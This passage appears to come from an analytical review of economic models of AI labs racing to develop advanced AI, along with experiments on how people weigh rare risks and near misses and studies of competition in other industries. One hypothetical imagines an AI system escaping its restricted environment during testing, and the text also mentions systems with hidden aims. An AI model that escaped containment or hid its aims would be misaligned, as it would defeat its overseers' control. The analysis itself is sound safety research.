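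Private knowledge can also reverse the effect of adding teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, which suggests that real people behave somewhat like these weak teams.

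Armstrong's result that public information makes a race more dangerous rests on the extreme assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which a small lead improves a competitor's odds but does not guarantee victory. Competitors in this model compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut more corners when they learn that they are close. Public information makes the race more dangerous only if small leads are very decisive. Publishing labs' progress, as some have proposed, would therefore be harmful in Armstrong's race but could help in a more uncertain one.

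Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms then spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three labs. A firm that can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development should also lead its rivals to slow down, and all of them may gain.

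### The most reckless lab

In Armstrong's model, the risk depends only on how careful the winner is. Polborn assumes instead that every competitor ends up with a working technology and that any of them can set off the catastrophe. Each competitor chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its own system. Looser restrictions make a system more competitive, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen.

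A lab that is stricter than one of its rivals could relax its restrictions to match the least careful lab's, improving its chance of winning without making a catastrophe any more likely. In equilibrium, all labs therefore have equally loose restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do. How loose these restrictions are depends only on the lab that values winning most relative to its fear of catastrophe. A lab that thinks a catastrophe unlikely would have much the same effect, because it also has less reason to hold back.

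Polborn argues that a large enough competitive advantage can outweigh the shared danger that is said to make labs careful. In his model, an exponent sets how decisive an advantage is. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning, and the chance of catastrophe rises steadily as labs loosen their restrictions. If the exponent is 3, a lab whose system is 1% stronger than a rival's has about 3% better odds against it, and two labs accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If the exponent is 30, the same advantage improves the odds by about 35%, and the labs accept a 42% chance. With a still larger exponent, they would drop all restrictions.

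These figures describe the safest outcome the labs can sustain. Complete recklessness is also always a possible equilibrium, because once one lab drops all its restrictions, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs. Polborn thinks competitors might settle on the safest equilibrium, as they would if they made their choices one after another.

The result also depends on the assumption that only the least cautious lab adds to the danger. If each additional uncontrolled system made a catastrophe more likely, a cautious lab would have a reason to stay cautious whatever its rivals did.

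### Stopping together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that," but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and use a two-firm model to examine why coordination is hard.

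Each firm advances its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have already built.

A firm deciding whether to go a little further weighs the proportional increase in its profits from advancing while its rival stands still against the added chance of disaster. If another month of work would permanently raise profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, the firm expects to gain about 1% by continuing. If the chance of disaster is 4%, it expects to lose about 1% and prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. In this model, a race can therefore begin as a prisoner's dilemma and become a stag hunt as the technology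 grows more dangerous.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race can't go beyond the point where the hazard equals the profit gain. Neither firm can gain by going further, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and, with nobody left to beat, will also prefer to stop. The race also won't end before the point where a firm without competition would have stopped.

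A race can be very dangerous even if there is a limit to how far it goes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, each unit of progress in a firm's own technology raises its profits by 30%, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows about 1.5-fold with each unit. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop after about one unit, and the formulas imply a 22% chance of disaster by then. If market shares respond moderately to a technological lead, the upper limit rises to about 3.5 units, and a race that reaches it has a 78% chance of ending in disaster.

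The limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and it remains exposed to the danger in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes. This takes a very long delay. In a second illustration, where disaster would arrive after one period of racing on average, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. When detection is fast, the firms still overshoot the limit because each would like the other to stop first, but they do so only briefly.

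Distrust is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. Keeping the second illustration's figures and an average detection delay of two periods, their formulas give three ranges:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, the firms might stop together or race forever, and either outcome can sustain itself.
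- Above 17%, endless racing by two willing firms becomes less and less likely as trust grows.

These thresholds are low because the illustration sets the hazard of racing at twice the proportional profit gain. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, only slightly above the profit gain of 0.5, the same formulas imply that the firms race until disaster whenever trust is below about 38%. Distrust is therefore most harmful when the danger is just large enough to make stopping worthwhile. The type that never stops need not be irrational, because a lab that sincerely estimated the hazard as lower than its profit gain would behave the same way, and its rivals might be unable to change its mind.

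Better monitoring doesn't always help. It reassures a firm that wants to stop first, because its rival will soon notice and can follow. But it also tempts each firm to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which can undermine a plan to stop at the same time. In the illustration, at a trust level of about 8%, the joint stop fails as detection improves, and detection has to become much faster before it is worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

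In the model, a firm that stops can't restart, and a signal that a firm has stopped is always true. A real lab could announce a pause and continue in secret, or stop training large models while improving its methods on small ones. Verifying a pause would therefore be harder for real labs than in the model, which treats the difficulty as a delay in receiving reliable news.

### How much the contest adds to the shared danger

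Labs in these models go too fast because they want to beat their rivals and because they ignore the losses that a catastrophe would impose on those rivals. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates these two reasons. It models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research to make each later stage less dangerous.

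In a model with three labs, a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. If they survive, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times better odds of beating that rival to the prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
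|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The second row partly supports critics who say that shared danger should make labs careful. If arriving early didn't help a lab win the prize, fear for its own business would slow it down almost as much as a rule binding all labs would, even though it ignored its rivals' losses. This fear isn't enough when arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning.

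Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a shared rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving the benefits later. A racing lab requires 8.3 points: 0.25 for the later benefits, 0.5 because it ignores its rivals' losses, and 7.5 because delay reduces its chance of winning.

The contest's share of the danger depends on which problem is fixed first, so it isn't simply 90%. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. If each lab must first count the full danger that its own research adds for everyone, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because each force strengthens the other.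 A lab that ignores most of the harm it may do will give more weight to any advantage from speed.

The answer also changes with the assumed danger. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 69% of that improvement if it comes before removing the labs' disregard for one another's losses, 20% if it comes after, and 44% on average, so the disregard matters slightly more.

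All these figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't show that labs do race this fast. It also can't reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the full-speed danger is below about 11.8%. AI researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10% are lower than that, though they aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

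The labs in this model value their businesses but not the lives of their staff. Lowering the prize's share of the total value of survival approximates a stronger wish to survive. If that share falls from half to a quarter while everything else stays the same, the chance of catastrophe in a race drops from 75% to about 49%. Fear of dying could therefore reduce the danger substantially and still leave it far above the 5.8% under a common rule.

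### One lab's restraint, open publication and the White House Accord

Because the prize rewards speed, a voluntary promise to slow down tends to break down. If one lab in Gan's model adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals reduce their research from 50% of computing power to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment, but they too expect it to work by changing what the other firms do.

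In Gan's model, open publication would slow the race if every lab released its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and any lab that sped up would bring the danger closer for everyone, including itself. But in practice, labs publish late and leave out part of their research, and foreign competitors can also use what they publish.

On September 29, 2026, the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties and no limit on how fast labs may develop AI.

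Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from arriving early. The accord could reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would feel safe enough to race faster, which would undo part of the benefit. If labs kept the same safety share and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

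Gan doesn't model the audits themselves. An auditor who found a dangerous fault might persuade a lab to delay a release, which would directly reduce the lab's speed. Whether the accord has this effect depends on how the companies carry it out, which is outside the model.

### Are fewer labs safer?

Some proposals for slowing the race would reduce the number of competitors, for example by encouraging mergers. The models differ on whether this would help. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in three of them, using the values above.

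| Model | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with capabilities unknown and e and μ equal to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Gan, with a 75% risk for three labs | 53% | 81% |
| Polborn, with an exponent of 30 | 42% | 32% |

Polborn's answer differs because an extra rival makes it harder to win by being slightly more reckless, while dying is just as bad for each person however many others die. In Gan's model, each additional lab reduces the share of the total loss that falls on any one lab and adds a rival from whom to take the prize. In both models a catastrophe ruins everyone, so this assumption alone is not enough to settle the question.

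In all three models, a lab without competitors would be safer than a lab with one. The models don't cover the other dangers of giving a single company control of the most powerful AI, and a merger in one country wouldn't remove competitors in another.

### When competition delays a release

Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. A release shows whether the system is safe. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market, but its rival learns from the result, because AI systems often use similar technology and so tend to have the same faults.

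Suppose two firms have products that are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 30% chance that they are unsafe, and private tests reveal nothing. A safe product would earn a total of 1 in each of two periods, while an unsafe one would cost its makers a total of 4. If both firms release immediately, they split the earnings or the loss equally, and each expects to earn 0.1. A firm that waits while its rival releases can enter in the second period if the product proves safe. It would then take 40% of the market, so it expects to earn 0.28 by waiting. A firm that releases first alone expects to lose 0.08, so neither does, and they miss a joint expected gain of 0.2.

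The opposite happens if private tests are perfect and the chance of danger is 21%. If both firms test first, each expects to earn 0.395. But a firm that releases early while the other tests expects 0.424, because it keeps 60% of the market if its product is safe. Both therefore release early, and each expects only 0.37. Choi and his co-authors call this a race to the bottom. They also find cases in which each firm would wait if the other did, but both release early because each fears missing out if the other doesn't wait.

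Free-riding of this kind works only if the firm that waits survives the first release. Choi and his co-authors assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and has only limited liability for the harm. These assumptions fit a system that gives dangerous advice or breaks down in a hospital. If the first unsafe release led to an irreversible loss of control, a rival that had waited would gain nothing from the lesson. Free-riding therefore gives labs the least reason to delay when the risk is an exotic catastrophe, although they might still wait to see how a rival's less dangerous model behaves before building a stronger one.

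### What the models assume about real labs

Race models usually treat each lab as a single decision-maker that knows the size of the danger. They therefore show that labs can race even when they understand the risk, but they can't show how much ignorance contributes in practice. They leave out labs whose engineers disagree about the risk or whose managers never hear the engineers' warnings.

The models also assume that being careful makes a lab slower or less competitive. They therefore apply to precautions that customers don't reward, such as waiting several months to find out whether a new system has hidden aims.

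Perhaps the most important unknown is how much a lead is worth. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. Polborn's results are even more sensitive to the value of a lead. None of these models uses data on AI labs to estimate this value. A six-month lead may matter little if customers can easily switch to a better model released later, but it could decide the race if AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader can't be caught.

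A lab may move quickly because of competitive pressure, despite its concerns about the danger, or because it thinks the danger is small. These explanations predict different responses when a lab can see that its rivals have slowed down. A lab under competitive pressure should slow down too, whereas one that thinks the danger negligible should take the opportunity to get ahead. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos fit the first explanation, but they are weak evidence because it is easy to support a pause that depends on every competitor joining.

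## Experiments on rare risks and on racing

In race models, a lab knows how dangerous its technology is and acts on that knowledge. Psychologists have tested whether people do this and found that it depends largely on how they learned about the danger.

Teams soon learn from everyday failures to take more care, but they can learn the opposite from experience with an exotic risk. Suppose skipping a test saves a week and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. A team that skips it 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of seeing no disaster. In that case, it will have saved 100 weeks, and the test will seem, from its own experience, to have been a waste of time. It would have to skip the test about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster.

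### Learning the odds from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, and each click drew a sample outcome from one of the gambles. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

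One of the six problems resembles deciding whether to pay for a precaution. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Twelve of the 25 who clicked had seen the large loss less often than its true probability would predict, and all 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

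Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if experience leads people to underweight rare events, though one was not statistically significant.

Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked 15 times, about seven times per button, and seven draws will miss a 10% event 48% of the time. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, against 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent draws.

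The psychologists Fox and Hadar objected that if students simply hadn't seen the rare event often enough, the experiment shows sampling error and nothing new about how people weigh risks. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, covering more than 70,000 choices, found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained when sampling error was almost absent.

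The undisputed part of the finding is enough to cause concern about exotic catastrophes. No one has a past AI catastrophe to learn from, so anyone who relied on experience alone would give such catastrophes no weight. The size of the effect measured in the experiment may not apply to them, because the rarest event tested had a probability of 2.5% and the stakes were less than a dollar per choice.

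### When people read about the danger first

People who read the odds tend to make the opposite mistake and choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Hertwig and colleagues offered students either a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who had learned the odds by sampling. Staff at frontier labs read and write about AI catastrophes, so on this evidence they might give exotic risks too much weight. Critics who think labs exaggerate these risks could fairly cite this result.

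But the students read exact probabilities that nobody disputed, while estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. People also often disregard probabilities. In an experiment on risky managerial decisions described in *High Stakes Decision Making*, only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. Another group received precise figures, but fewer than 20% of them mentioned probability when explaining their reasoning. The same work argues that individuals and firms often treat a small chance of a great loss as zero.

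Lab staff have read the warnings and then seen one model after another released without a catastrophe. Experiments that combine a description with repeated feedback suggest that experience soon outweighs the description. When people repeatedly choose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first, but within five rounds most of them prefer the gamble. A new employee who has just read a report on loss of control may therefore resemble the students who read the odds, while a manager who has approved twenty releases may be closer to those who clicked. If so, concern should fall as people oversee more releases, and researchers could test this by surveying lab staff.

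### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people often draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss, which could teach them about a danger without the harm of a disaster. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure. According to Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), participants also thought managers more deserving of promotion after a near miss than after a failure, although the decisions were the same.

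In a second set of experiments, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, with estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but those who also read about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

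If this happens at AI labs, a manager's stated probability of catastrophe may be a poor guide to how he will act. He could keep saying 10% in interviews while each narrow escape makes him more comfortable with the next release.

Escaping a disaster justifies only a little reassurance. If the chance of disaster per attempt is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the best estimate is 5.5%, and one attempt without a disaster lowers it only to about 5.3%. A near miss is worse news than an uneventful attempt because something did go wrong.

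Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied responses to near misses in hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for groups with very different levels of expertise. Suppose an AI system escapes its restricted environment during testing and an engineer happens to notice. The lab could record this as proof that its monitoring works or as an escape stopped only by luck. These experiments suggest that the lab would be more cautious afterwards if it recorded the escape as stopped only by luck.

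Later work broadly supports the original result. In a study reported in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, participants judged imaginary pilots who had close calls about the same as pilots whose flights were uneventful, though all had taken off into the same conditions. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes risky choices after near misses to neglect of base rates (how often such failures happen in general) and tests in four studies whether concrete, case-by-case thinking worsens this neglect. Even a well-understood near miss may not keep people careful for long. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports that, as time passed after a failed attack, people saw similar attacks as less of a risk and came to believe the attempt had been further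 from succeeding.

Organizations can do better than individuals in a laboratory. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes research by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley which found that airlines learn from close calls, though imperfectly. But airlines fly so often that they have many close calls to study, and they can learn only from those that somebody reports. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that Madsen also examined two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was weak. An organization under commercial pressure might therefore hear of fewer near misses while having more of them.

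### How managers treat small probabilities

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Shapira reviewed studies of executives and concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability, that critical performance targets strongly affect their decisions, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. A manager who gives little weight to the probability of a large loss might not pay much more for a precaution that halves that probability than for one that barely changes it.

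The role of targets may matter more for AI labs. A manager can miss a release date or a revenue goal next month, with consequences for his career. Cutting the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% doesn't help him meet a target unless someone sets one for safety, for instance by forbidding a release until the model passes a particular test. Such a rule could influence managers who would ignore the risk estimate behind it.

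In *Risk Taking*, Shapira later surveyed 700 managers and found that they imagined possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. A separate postal survey of British managers found that they were similarly insensitive to probabilities and strongly emphasized how bad the outcome could be. These habits don't always lead to neglect. A manager who can vividly imagine losing control of an AI system may take the danger more seriously than a small probability would justify, while one who finds the scenario absurd may dismiss it whatever its estimated probability.

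Experience influences which scenarios seem plausible. In Brink News' *Which Biases Are Impacting Your Decision Making*, Howard Kunreuther, who studies how people and firms handle disasters, discusses interviews with executives of 100 multinational companies. Executives with little experience of disaster tended to believe that one would not strike. He also says firms tend to forget disruptions within a few years, and that a firm that looks only at the low probability of an event next year may never consider the event's consequences.

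In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the law professor Jonathan Wiener offers a general account of why people neglect rare catastrophes. In the tragedy of the commons, each fisherman gains by taking more fish, and together they deplete the stock. But they can see their catches shrink and may agree on limits in time. People facing a rare catastrophe have no such decline to observe. Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have none for these catastrophes. Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may trouble them little more than a million. And legal penalties deter too little, as in the worst cases of the judgment-proof problem.

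Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, though the reverse is often true of familiar dangers. This fits AI labs, where some of the people who know the technology best are the most alarmed. It also means that customers and investors may not share that alarm, in which case they won't reward a company for acting on it.

### A simulated race

None of these experiments included a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds.

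The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

A player who won or tied the race risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The risk equalled the share of their moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives one player's expected points, calculated from these rules, if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

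| Choices in every round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| This player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| This player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by being reckless, whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, two cautious players do much better than two reckless ones, but a cautious player with a reckless rival does worst. Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which made Unsafe more tempting than it looks in the table. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who made a single Unsafe move against a rival who always played Safe would win the prize at a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

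Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict that player's moves. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers then added the group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This increase was modest given how much lower the risk was, and it was not statistically significant in the regressions.

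Domingos and Han's predictions failed, so they ran exploratory analyses, which produced the finding in the article's title. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice, on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. When the regression simply adds the effects of the previous moves and the players' positions, the coefficient for the rival's Unsafe move is 0.863, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

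Other versions of the analysis give smaller estimates. In the most detailed one, the coefficient for a player who has just played Safe in a roughly level race is 0.607, which raises a 50% chance to 65%. Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. Its coefficient is 0.282, which raises a 50% chance to 57% and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimates may therefore reflect pairs that had settled into Unsafe play rather than a response to the rival's latest move.

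The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed regression, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.3 if both players had just played Safe (p = 0.048). The result is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The coefficients also imply that players who had just played Unsafe were slightly less likely to do so again if they were behind. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim only for players who had just played Safe, and that evidence is borderline.

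A player's position is hard to interpret because it depends on earlier moves. Every Safe move gains 1 step and every Unsafe move gains 1.5, so a player can be behind only if the rival has played Unsafe more often. Being behind therefore partly reflects a player's own caution, and players were not assigned to that position at random. Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal. They also cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Those experiments make an effect of falling behind more plausible than Domingos and Han's figures alone do.

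They also built a model in which players imitate whoever earns more. Players could always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the rival's last move. With strong imitation, the model favours always playing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying at 90%. But it fits the participants' behaviour best when imitation is very weak and much of the play is random. The model offers a possible explanation of the pattern but does not independently test it.

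### From players to boards

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell from the results whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. A reckless winner also risked only his own earnings, not his opponent's. In most race models, by contrast, a catastrophe ruins careful labs too, which can change how much risk labs take. An experiment that included players without rivals and made setbacks hurt both competitors would address both gaps.

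The players also saw their accumulated risk on the screen in every round, and a setback could come only at the end. They were therefore deciding from a description of the risk, and a run of rounds without a setback could not lead them to underestimate it. Lab executives have no display of their accumulated risk. If they underestimate the danger as well as fear their rivals, the experiment captures only the effect of rivalry.

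An online player had two minutes to decide alone, with a few pounds at stake, but a board can take weeks, hire experts and ask for a second opinion. Its members may also have to defend their decision in court. These advantages might correct the errors of individuals. But directors depend on what managers choose to tell them, and a board that has approved many successful releases has the same misleading record as the managers who proposed them. NASA participants in Dillon and Tinsley's study tended to treat a lucky escape as a success, which suggests that professional experience doesn't remove this tendency, although they were rating an imaginary manager and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

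## Statistical studies of other industries

Airlines, mines and garages work under commercial pressure and keep records of what goes wrong, so economists can check whether that pressure makes organizations careless. It is hard to separate the effect of pressure from the effects of other differences between organizations. For example, bad management may cause an airline both to lose money and to have more accidents, even if the losses don't cause the accidents. The more convincing studies therefore compare organizations under pressure with a group that is similar in most respects but doesn't face the same pressure.

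### Racing to publish

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition lowers the quality of research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, and no team can see its rivals' progress. Each team deposits its result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of how well its model fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these measures to assess quality.

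They first predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what was known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The higher-ranked projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race with another team. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

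Adjusting for protein size, since promising proteins might be harder to work on, shrank the quality gap by only about 10%, and the same senior scientist tended to produce worse structures on more promising projects. Hill and Stein also compared these results with those of structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, against more than four-fifths for other scientists, so being first matters less to them. The quality of their structures also fell as projects became more promising, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes is the estimated effect of competition, which is 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work.

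This estimate is too low if the genomics groups also cared somewhat about being first. It is too high if difficult proteins caused more trouble for ordinary laboratories than for the genomics groups, whose structures were smaller and simpler on average.

A survey experiment supports the causal reading, though it found a much smaller effect on quality. The researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told they probably had no rival. Yet they planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, and between 5% and 10% fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Only about one in ten of the biologists contacted replied, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks.

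Other teams later solved many of the rushed structures again, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at roughly $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Rushing in this field therefore mostly meant paying for the same work twice. A lab that lost control of an AI system by rushing might have no chance to redo the work.

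### Competing for customers who want leniency

Car owners want their cars to pass emissions tests, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone nearby. New York State licenses private stations to run the tests at a fixed price, so they can't compete by charging less. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year, so failing a car puts the station's future repair work at risk.

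*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a station raised the chance that a car would pass there by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for area and the car's model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars fail, so with each extra competitor, a station passed slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about six competitors.

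Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect of nearby stations on leniency was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations after a failure.

A testing rule that differs by model year offers further evidence of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car computer's stored data, but this also resets several indicators, which recover only after a good deal of driving. A car from model year 2000 or earlier could be tested with two indicators unset, but a newer car with only one, so erasing the data was more likely to work on older cars. Competition raised the pass rate for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. The researchers compared all the older cars with all the newer ones,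 so some of the difference could come from age. They also inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it.

New stations responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established stations did. If AI labs behave similarly, a late entrant with few users would be the most likely to relax its safeguards. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that used emissions measured outside the laboratory and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

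The closest parallel at a frontier lab is a safeguard that customers dislike, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology but also some harmless ones. A customer who switches to a less strict model gets more help, while the added risk of a pandemic falls on everyone. The parallel is weaker for precautions that customers never notice.

### When money is short

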